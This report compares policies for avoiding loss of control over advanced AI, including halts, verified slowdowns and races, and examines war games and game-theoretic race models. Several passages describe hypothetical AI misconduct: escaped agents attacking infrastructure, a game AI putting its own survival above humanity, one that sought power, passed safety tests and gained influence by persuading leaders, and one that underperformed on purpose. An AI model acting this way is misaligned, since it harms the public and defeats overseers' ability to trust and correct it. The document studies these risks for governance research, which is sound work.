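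The team wants governments to build an off switch and eventually use it. The off switch is the equipment, law and institutions that would let governments find and stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. Using it would halt the most advanced development until researchers can show that it is safe to resume, possibly decades later. Narrow AI, for medicine for example, could continue. A government that doubts the danger might still agree to build the switch. A disaster short of extinction might then persuade it to agree to a halt, but such a warning may never come. Humans could still lose control of AI if the switch comes too late, or if the halt breaks down before researchers know how to resume development safely.

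A halt scores at least as well as every other trajectory on all four dangers. It would still do so if a reader struck out the column for loss of control, so the ranking in the table does not depend on alignment being hard. It depends much more on what the table leaves out. The team lists the drawbacks of a halt separately: it is difficult to achieve, it delays the benefits of AI, and it is not a complete strategy. None of these enters the ratings. The "low" for loss of control therefore applies to a halt that governments have already agreed to and kept. For a government deciding whether to attempt one, the risk is

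risk = *q* × (risk if the halt lasts) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if it fails)

where *q* is the probability that the halt takes effect and lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of losing control is 5 percent under a lasting halt, 60 percent after a failed one, and 30 percent under threats of sabotage. Trying for a halt is then safer than relying on sabotage only if *q* is above about 55 percent. MIRI's advice to start with the off switch makes sense in these terms, because working machinery for monitoring AI would raise *q* before anyone had to bet on it.

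A halt gets the best possible rating on every danger except lock-in, since an institution that can stop AI projects everywhere is itself powerful. MIRI's summary rates this danger as less serious than the paper does. It describes the risk as relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, and more serious if a halt follows a successful national project, when one country already dominates the rest. A government that plans to win the race before negotiating a halt would therefore run a greater risk of lock-in.

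### The five options in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026, presents the choice as it might look to an American president in 2029, after an election fought largely over AI. Kokotajlo described the options to 80,000 Hours, in order from the least intervention to the most cooperation:

- Plan D, for "default", lets companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can. They put AI in charge of research, weapons and robot factories in order to beat China.
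- Plan C, "burn the lead", continues the race but gives up part of the American lead for regulation and safety work.
- Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects, which might buy a little more time.
- Plan S shuts advanced AI development down.
- Plan A slows it down under a deal with China that each side can verify, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The race plans differ mainly in how much time they leave for safety. Under Plan C, American regulation can slow development by no more than a few months, or China wins. Kokotajlo thinks that aligning a superintelligence will probably take more than a year. He expects developers to have to stop several times, reassess, and perhaps train a system again with a different design. If *N* is the time that alignment requires and *T* is the time that a plan buys, humans keep control only if

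*T* ≥ *N*

*T* is close to zero in Plan D, a few months in Plan C, somewhat more in Plan B, and about ten years in Plan A, which includes an option to extend the pause. Kokotajlo is not sure that ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. He relies on AI systems at the level of human experts to do most of the work, once researchers can trust them.

By Kokotajlo's own account, the few months in Plan C may be an underestimate. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because he thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow too. If he is right, the American lead would shrink more slowly during a pause than in the race plans. Plan C would still have to gain more than a year to pass his test.

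### Why the talks fail

Plans B, C and D could each be a president's first choice or a fallback after failed negotiations with China. In the AI Futures Project's short scenarios for these plans, the talks fail each time because the United States will not let China verify American compliance with a deal, which China finds unacceptable. The race continues, and in Plan B it turns into open conflict.

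China's refusal to accept an unverified slowdown is understandable because America is ahead. If America promised to slow down and secretly carried on, China might discover the deception only when it faced an American superintelligence. America's refusal to be inspected is also understandable, because inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how it does it. America has the most valuable secrets to lose and, because it expects to win, the least reason to accept inspection.

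In these scenarios, the talks collapse before China has a chance to cheat, because America will not open its own data centres. America could change that without any concession from China. Debates about arms control, by contrast, often focus on whether the other side would cheat.

A government that wanted a deal with China might not be able to verify one in time. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If a president took office in January 2029 and superintelligence were due in 2030, a government that had not begun this work beforehand might have nothing to offer China. Either a political refusal or a lack of monitoring technology would leave the president with Plans B, C and D, or with a shutdown that nobody could verify.

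The failed talks show how refusing inspections can lead to a race. They are weaker evidence that refusal is the most likely obstacle, because the writers chose it. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes among the ten most common objections to the plan that America would never agree to it and that China would never agree to it. A story in which China turned inspectors away would end in the same race but require a different remedy.

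### A verified slowdown or a shutdown

Plans A and S both need verification. Under Plan S, governments stop making AI more capable, whereas under Plan A they keep developing it slowly and use each generation of systems to help with alignment. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but expects it to be unstable and hard to get countries to accept.

Alexander gives several reasons not to go too slowly. Treaties break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country that has hidden some of its chips could build a dangerous system with them after a decade or more. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a university-sized laboratory could train a system that once needed an enormous data centre. Delay also leaves the world exposed to pandemics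 and nuclear war, which safe AI might help to prevent.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of about a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 52 percent chance of surviving ten years, a 27 percent chance of surviving twenty, and a 4 percent chance of surviving fifty. MIRI's team thinks a halt might have to last for decades. At these odds, a halt probably would not last that long, so MIRI needs either a much sturdier agreement or a quicker solution to alignment.

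Soares draws the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of alignment. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway, according to comments that Mowshowitz quotes. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, although he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. So Plan S is preferable if the deal is likely to hold and stronger AI is likely to give little help with safety, while Plan A is preferable if the deal is likely to weaken with time and stronger AI is likely to be useful and manageable.

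Even its proponents consider Plan A unsafe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if governments adopt it. Given the 48 percent chance that the deal fails within ten years, at most about 31 percent of those failures could lead to catastrophe (0.15 / 0.48). Yet he thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present racing conditions. The figures are consistent only if many of the failures are mild, or if several years of slower work leave the world much better prepared for a renewed race. They may also come from separate estimates that nobody reconciled.

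The table below sets MIRI's trajectories beside the five plans.

| Strategy | Route to loss of control | Competing danger | Role of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation (MIRI) | Companies build systems that they cannot steer | Terrorism with openly published models | None between states |
| Plan D, race | AI takes over research and weapons with no time for safety | A few companies gain extreme power | America refuses it, so talks fail |
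| US national project (MIRI) | The government must build before it understands | War and dictatorship | Little; the aim is to win without an agreement |
| Plan C, burn the lead | A few months are too short to solve alignment | The same as in Plan D | America refuses it, so talks fail |
| Plan B, sabotage China | Sabotage buys too little extra time | War with China | America refuses it, so talks fail |
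| Threats of sabotage (MIRI) | Rivals overlook or tolerate a dangerous project | Escalation to war | States must see each other's projects, by spying or by agreement |
| Halt with an off switch (MIRI) | The switch comes too late or the halt breaks down | Lock-in | Essential |
| Plan S, shutdown | The deal collapses before anyone has solved alignment | A renewed race in worse conditions | Essential for as long as the ban lasts |
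| Plan A, verified slowdown | A dangerous system passes the safety checks, or the deal collapses | A renewed race with far more compute | Essential, and America must accept it too |

### Analyses that sort futures differently

Other groups compare futures rather than policies, and their results depend on what they vary. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in July 2025. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* arranges five futures by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control its development, and gives each two endings.

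In CFG's "Plateau" future, AI never becomes capable enough to take over. Developers run out of good data from the internet, artificial data proves expensive and ineffective, and extra computing power achieves less and less. AI agents still struggle with tasks that have many steps. By 2029 this leads either to "A Bright Winter", in which slower and widely shared AI makes societies more resilient, or to "Decentralised Mayhem", in which openly available systems fuel cyberattacks and provoke a public backlash. Systems in the second ending are out of control in the everyday sense, but people can still respond, so the loss of control is at worst bounded. The plateau prevents a takeover whatever governments do. However, progress since 2025 is evidence against a plateau, because AI systems have outgrown the standard test of time horizons.

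In a report published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, Cass-Beggs and da Mota set the level of human control, the speed and the number of leading developers in advance. An AI escapes in their "Rogue ASI" scenario, but not in the scenarios of dictatorship, great-power war or gradual disempowerment. Because they chose the level of control beforehand, the rogue ending cannot show which policy would cause or prevent a loss of control. Their scenarios are more useful for checking whether a government has prepared for each possibility.

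*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), by the London AI company Conjecture, bases its scenarios on the incentives of states. It argues that if no international arrangement can prevent the development of dangerous AI, the superpowers will race to build systems that would give one of them an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. If such systems are feasible, the race can end in three ways: one superpower wins and dominates the world, a trailing power that expects defeat attacks first and starts a major war, or the developers lose control of their AI. The paper adds that smaller countries would have little influence over the outcome and would be safe only if a superpower won without a devastating war, kept control of its AI and then respected their independence.

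A government that avoids one of Conjecture's endings may reach another. Better alignment alone would remove the uncontrolled superintelligence ending but could make the war ending more likely. If it became certain that developers could control their AI, the trailing power would have more reason to attack, because a rival's victory would be permanent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fears a different outcome in its two scenarios for America and China in 2028. In the bad one, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI, and the best models make repression automatic and widespread. Anthropic concludes that democracies must lead in AI. Readers who fear this outcome most have a reason to prefer a national project or Plan C, which both protect the American lead, and to see a long halt as a risk. Anthropic also sells advanced AI, so the policy it recommends would suit its business.

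### How much the assumptions decide

In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Andy Masley, an early reviewer of *AI 2040*, listed four assumptions that a reader has to grant: AI progresses extremely fast, alignment is currently very difficult, AI can replace people throughout the economy, and governments around the world manage things well under Plan A. Masley has no firm view on any of the four, but after granting them, he was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions.

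Which plan looks best depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment took only a few weeks, Plan C would give enough time to keep control. Kokotajlo would still object to it, because his second and third greatest worries are the concentration of power and a third world war. One to three companies could end up doing most of the world's work while deciding in private what their AI should value. If alignment needs fifty years, or if AI cannot help with it, Plan A fails along with the race plans. Plan A has its clearest advantage when alignment cannot be solved in a few months but can be solved in about ten years with help from AI.

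The case against light-touch regulation would also be much weaker if progress were slow and AI did not greatly accelerate its own development, because companies and regulators could then correct many failures as they appeared. The journalist Timothy Lee found *AI 2040* implausible from the start because he does not accept that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, disagrees with Lee but grants that anyone who does not expect it soon should oppose Plan A. The comparisons cannot settle this dispute because they assume fast progress.

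MIRI's ranking depends less on assumptions about alignment, as the table of ratings showed, but just as much on assumptions about the speed of AI progress. If nobody is close to building anything dangerous, a halt sacrifices a lot for little benefit. An off switch sacrifices less and offers some protection if danger is closer than expected, but it still requires countries to accept monitoring for a danger that may be far away.

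### When the judge is also an advocate

The two groups that compared policies directly each recommend the option that came out best in their own comparison. MIRI's team wants a halt, and the AI Futures Project wants Plan A. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote for an initiative that CIGI created to advance international governance of AI risks, and their call for immediate government action fits that purpose. This does not make the analyses wrong, since people may recommend a policy because they compared the alternatives honestly. But several such reports do not amount to several independent results, especially as the groups talk to one another. CFG, for instance, gathered informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team while developing its own scenarios.

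A bigger problem is that *AI 2040* does not hold the conduct of governments constant. According to Alexander, Plan A deliberately has America make only good choices, while other countries act as they would in reality, even when that means obstructing America. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, America makes the bad choice that ruins the talks. So part of Plan A's advantage comes from a wiser American government. A fair test would also include Plan C run wisely and Plan A run carelessly. The limit of a few months would still hurt Plan C, but the gap between the two plans might be smaller.

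Friedman argues more sharply that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A before its release, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism.

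The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours, its authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like it happening, while Friedman gives their individual estimates as 3 to 15 percent. On either range, they think governments are more likely to end up with one of the other plans. The quality of the scenarios for those plans is therefore important, but they are much shorter. In the suggestions for further work in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) observes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much detail, and he calls for competing scenarios of the same length.

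## War games and tabletop exercises

A war game is an exercise in which some players are rivals, usually because they represent opposing states. Any player in a tabletop exercise may refuse to do what a plan requires, so exercises are a natural way to test a scenario like *AI 2040*, in which America makes only good choices.

### How an exercise runs

The facilitator gives each player a role, such as president or head of an AI company, and describes the opening situation. In each turn, the players discuss, bargain and say what they will do. The facilitator decides what happens as a result and describes the next situation, which may be a week or several months later. Many of these rulings are quick judgements. If one player sabotages a rival's data centre, for example, the facilitator has a few minutes to decide whether the attack works and how long it delays the rival.

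A game also needs a way to set the AI's values. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's games. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a US president, his chief of staff and a single representative of the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that bore humans no malice but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

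In RAND's exercises, no one plays the AI. The designers decide beforehand what the AI has done, and an expert briefs the players on it. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, the teams represent governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's game | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
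|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually four teams | 8–14 people | 11–14 people in each run |
| Length | 4–5 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Reported games | 43 in four years | Over 30 | 4 |
| Source of the AI's behaviour | Play between teams and facilitators | A player, with values set by chance | The script |
| Games that ended in loss of control | No published count | No published count | All 4, because the script required it |

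### A loss-of-control exercise from start to finish

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise begins after humans have lost control of an AI, though the players don't know it yet. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and report on the runs in *Infinite Potential*. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor.

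An expert opens the exercise with a briefing on a huge cyberattack that has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deploy forces quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have been damaging. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was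 to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The players also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but they did not know which systems were vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of these systems, and some come from abroad. Several players suggested building physical off switches into such machines, but in two runs others worried about security and civil rights.

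The second turn takes place a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. Players in every run wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they would need to coordinate a response.

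In two runs, the players debated what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. The players did not reach agreement in either run. In every run, at least some players saw the escaped AI as a reason to keep developing AI quickly, because they thought defending against AI cyberattacks would probably require AI.

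The exercise ends with the AI still at large. The facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions, but nobody rules on whether a counterattack would have worked. The outcome could still be either bounded or strict loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale. The four runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often officials would fail to stop an escaped AI.

The players did not negotiate an agreement either. All four groups wanted to work with China and thought a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help. But everyone advised the same president and nobody played the Chinese government, so the players could not find out how it would answer. Chinese officials facing similar attacks might well have suspected that an American warning about a rogue AI was a cover story. A game with two rival teams could test this.

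### RAND's wider series

Robot Insurgency is part of a RAND series of exercises about the "day after" AGI. By autumn 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run nine scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the number of runs as in the hundreds. Girven says the exercises aim to prepare people rather than to predict what will happen, and RAND has not published a count of endings for the whole series.

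The Two Moonshots scenario, from another of the *Infinite Potential* reports (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), is more relevant to verification. China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. Credible technical verification was one of the needs that recurred over six runs. Officials must first establish whether the company's claim is true. This differs from checking that a rival is keeping a treaty, but a government that cannot judge a system in its own country would struggle to judge one abroad.

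The exercises that RAND published in 2026 mostly deal with people misusing AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in the *Infinite Potential* series, report on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Treaty talks that began only after an AI had escaped would probably be too slow as well, since the Robot Insurgency players had one week.

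### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027, midway through the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The project's *About Us* page says this is the last point in the story that feels anything like a robust prediction, because governments will consider extreme measures afterwards. Players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

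Most games end with the development of superintelligence, which does what people intended in some games and is misaligned in others. Sometimes the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have a third world war. Without a count of the endings, nobody outside the project can tell how common takeovers are.

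One player has described a game that humans won easily and another that the AIs won easily. In the first, the US president was competent and very worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause its development. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose America. In the second, the Chinese government was competent and worried, while the American government and companies behaved much as the players expected them to in reality.

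China did seek an agreement in the second game, but it had little to offer. The United States had far more computing power and preferred to win the race, even at some risk of a takeover. The game had begun only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to change anyone's mind. The AI sought power but accepted some ethical limits, so it passed the American companies' safety tests, which checked for flagrant misbehaviour. It gained influence mainly by persuasion, since every leader relied on AI advisers by then.

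The talks in this game failed because America did not want a deal. In the AI Futures Project's own short scenarios, talks fail because America refuses to let China inspect its data centres. Better monitoring equipment might have removed one of America's excuses in this game, but it would not have made America want a deal. For that, the American players had to believe that winning the race was dangerous. Two games are too few to show which obstacle is more common, particularly as the organisers chose each government's attitude in advance.

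The game is also not fully independent of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* drew on such games, and later games began from a point in its story. A takeover in one of these games shows that other people can reach the same ending from the same assumptions, but it is not evidence for the assumptions.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the longest record of the three programmes. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It found that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of AI development. Axios adds that teams that fall behind sometimes turn to military action, as Conjecture's analysis predicts a trailing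 superpower would.

International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. In the AI Futures Project's short scenarios, by contrast, talks collapse before any agreement is reached. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report patterns that facilitators noticed, but not how many games ended in loss of control or how many agreements failed because nobody could check compliance. Facilitators are well placed to see patterns, but they also tend to remember a dramatic collapse better than an agreement that worked.

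Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten the game had not worked, and his team considers the in-person version more instructive than the online one. Players may need several hours to develop the trust or suspicion that determines whether an agreement holds. If so, RAND's two-hour format is better suited to finding gaps in equipment and plans than to studying diplomacy.

### What a game can show

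Exercises are good at exposing steps that planners take for granted. A policy paper can recommend shutting down infected systems in one sentence, but a player who has to give the order must work out which systems to shut down, who owns them and how to reach the owners if the telephones are unsafe. One group of players is enough to reveal such a gap, even if those players are not typical. Players can also rehearse work outside a crisis. METR (2026) ran a two-hour game in which three of its researchers pretended to have AIs that could do tasks of about 200 working hours, to learn how their jobs would change.

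Games also produce events that a single author would be unlikely to invent. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, observed that even a careful person cannot list the things that would never occur to them. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. In another, the American AI was aligned and deliberately underperformed to slow things down. The other players noticed the underperformance and concluded that the AI was plotting against them. Anyone who treats underperformance as a warning sign, as the safety team in *AI 2027* does, could make the same mistake.

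A game cannot supply the probability of an ending. Let *m* be the chance that the dice make the AI misaligned, and *f* the chance that the players then fail to stop it. If only a misaligned AI takes over,

P(takeover in the game) = *m* × *f*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that players fail to stop a misaligned AI three times out of four. If the dice make the AI misaligned in two games out of three, half of all games end in a takeover. If they make it misaligned in only one game out of three, a quarter do, even though the players are equally good at stopping it. The organisers choose the odds of misalignment, so only the players' failure rate contains any information about human decisions, and even that rate depends on how much the facilitator lets the AI do.

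The person playing the AI is another source of error. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his, so a human player may make a takeover look harder than it would be. But a facilitator who wants to allow for superhuman ability can let doubtful plans succeed, especially attempts at persuasion, which could make a takeover look too easy. The player who described the two games with opposite results doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

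The players are not a random sample of decision-makers. In the Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials, 11 of them in the same run. The rest were analysts RAND picked for their knowledge of AI and security. People who accept an invitation to an exercise on AI crises probably take the danger more seriously than the average cabinet member. They also know that it is a game, and bad choices in it do not harm their careers or their countries.

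### The record of nuclear war games

Nuclear strategists have also spent seventy years trying to study a catastrophe that had never happened. In the 1950s, RAND analysts developed political games in which teams of experts played the American and Soviet governments. In 1961 Schelling ran games about a crisis over Berlin for the Kennedy administration, and the organisers were struck by how hard it was to start a war. RAND first used its "day after" format in the early 1990s, for crises over the spread of nuclear weapons.

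The endings of these games varied widely. In a 2018 study of Cold War game records, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that American officials and experts were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Yet Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon game in 1983, escalated to an all-out nuclear exchange. The historian of strategy Paul Bracken puts the simulated deaths in its first exchanges at half a billion. Escalation would seem almost inevitable to someone who knew only Proud Prophet and nearly impossible to someone who knew only the Berlin games. Organisers of AI games therefore have good reason to publish every ending, including the uneventful ones.

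Nuclear war games have two advantages over AI games. Their designers know roughly what a warhead destroys and how long a missile takes to arrive, while designers of AI games have to guess how fast a system improves and what it can break into. An expert can also play a Soviet leader fairly convincingly, because both are human and the expert can study what Soviet leaders said and did, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence.

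Later researchers made nuclear games more informative by turning them into experiments. In one published in 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave 580 players the same crisis but varied between groups whether each side's nuclear command system had a weakness that hackers could exploit. Confidence that they could hack the enemy made players more willing to attack its nuclear forces, but fear of being hacked did not lead them to use nuclear weapons first. Such a comparison can show how a single change affects people's decisions, even if the overall rate of escalation is unrealistic.

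AI games could use the same design to study verification. Some groups would be able to reliably check each other's data centres and others would not, with everything else the same, and researchers would compare the number of agreements reached. As a small step in this direction, Smith and colleagues at RAND plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly trace an attack to its source, the ability that the first four groups most wanted.

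## Game-theoretic models of the race and of cheating

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A formal model leaves out the personalities and accidents of a war game, but anyone can check its reasoning, or change one number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

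### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The report became a journal article in 2016, and later modellers still start from it. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

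A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is small, the teams are almost equally skilled and the most reckless one wins.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

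*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Doubling the number of teams is therefore exactly as dangerous as doubling the enmity between them. Each team fears the disaster, yet it counts only the danger in races that it would win itself, so a shared fear does not stop the race.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford caution. If everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, because at that level the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake that it prefers to lose. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

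| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and on *μ*, which measures how much capability matters. For two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 2, the risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. The exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

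This result complicates the case for inspection, because an inspector who reveals that two countries are nearly tied gives both a reason to cut corners on safety if the agreement fails. An inspector who reports only whether a country is complying would avoid much of this problem. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. However, the teams in their model cannot make agreements, including one to stop racing. Each team chooses only how carefully to race.

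### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

Governments that consider stopping usually worry that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is the wrong model. Their argument starts from two beliefs held by people who want America to race: that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

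If both beliefs are true, a race risks war, loss of control and dictatorship by whoever commands the ASI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Katzke and Futerman also argue that if the first belief is true, loss of control is more likely, because an advantage over every army and every other AI system requires an extremely fast jump in capability.

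Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. Racing is then the better choice only if the other side races. In their illustration, two states that cooperate get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that was cheated, which would contradict their text.) If *r* is the probability that the rival cooperates, a state should cooperate when

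10*r* ≥ 2*r* + (1 − *r*)

or when *r* is at least one ninth. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. The low figure comes from the large gap between 10 and the other payoffs, however, and they chose that gap for illustration.

Their second example shows how a state that fears ASI might build it anyway. Suppose America sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of an ASI if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back. If America considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, since 10 percent is less than 20. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5 percent, America would hold back, even though it had learned nothing new about the technology.

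Katzke and Futerman go too far when they write that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown would make both countries prefer to have no ASI. The danger would have to be large compared with the prize, so a government that put it at 5 percent and badly wanted to win could still prefer to race alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

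### A worked example

The following payoffs are invented. Mutual restraint is worth 60 to each state, sole control of ASI is worth 100, losing to a rival who keeps control is worth 10, and loss of control is worth 0 to everyone. The chance of losing control is *p* if one state races and *q* if both do. A state that races alone expects 100(1 − *p*), and its rival expects 10(1 − *p*). If two evenly matched states race and control survives, each has a 50% chance of getting 100 and a 50% chance of getting 10, so each expects 55(1 − *q*) overall.

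| What a state expects if | *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| both restrain themselves | 60 | 60 |
| it races alone | 80 | 50 |
| both race | 33 | 16.5 |
| it holds back and the rival races | 8 | 5 |

With the lower risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A lone racer expects 80, which beats the 60 from restraint, so each state is tempted to cheat. Suppose that the rival catches the cheat and answers by racing with probability *d*. Cheating stops paying when

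80(1 − *d*) + 33*d* ≤ 60

which requires *d* to be at least 20/47, or about 43 percent.

With the higher risks, a lone racer expects only 50, so a state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat. It still has a reason to race if it expects the rival to, because 16.5 is better than 5. If *r* is again the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

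60*r* + 5(1 − *r*) ≥ 50*r* + 16.5(1 − *r*)

A state should therefore restrain itself only if it is at least 53.5 percent sure that the other will (11.5/21.5).

The temptation to cheat shrinks gradually as *p* rises and disappears at *p* = 0.4, where racing alone is worth exactly 60. At *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, for example, the rate at which cheating must be caught and answered has already fallen to about 24 percent.

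### Deterrence and reassurance

Verification serves a different purpose in each column of the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, it deters cheating because each state expects the other to detect a violation and respond. In the assurance game, it lets each state see that the other is complying, which gives it reason to comply too. As uncontrolled superintelligence becomes more likely, inspections matter less for deterrence and more for reassurance.

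Suppose a government in the higher-risk case thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is holding back. That is below the 53.5 percent threshold for restraint, so it would race. It then receives a clean report from inspectors who catch half of all cheats and never accuse an innocent state. The probability that the rival is holding back rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 percent, so restraint becomes the better choice and the inspections prevent a race that neither side wanted.

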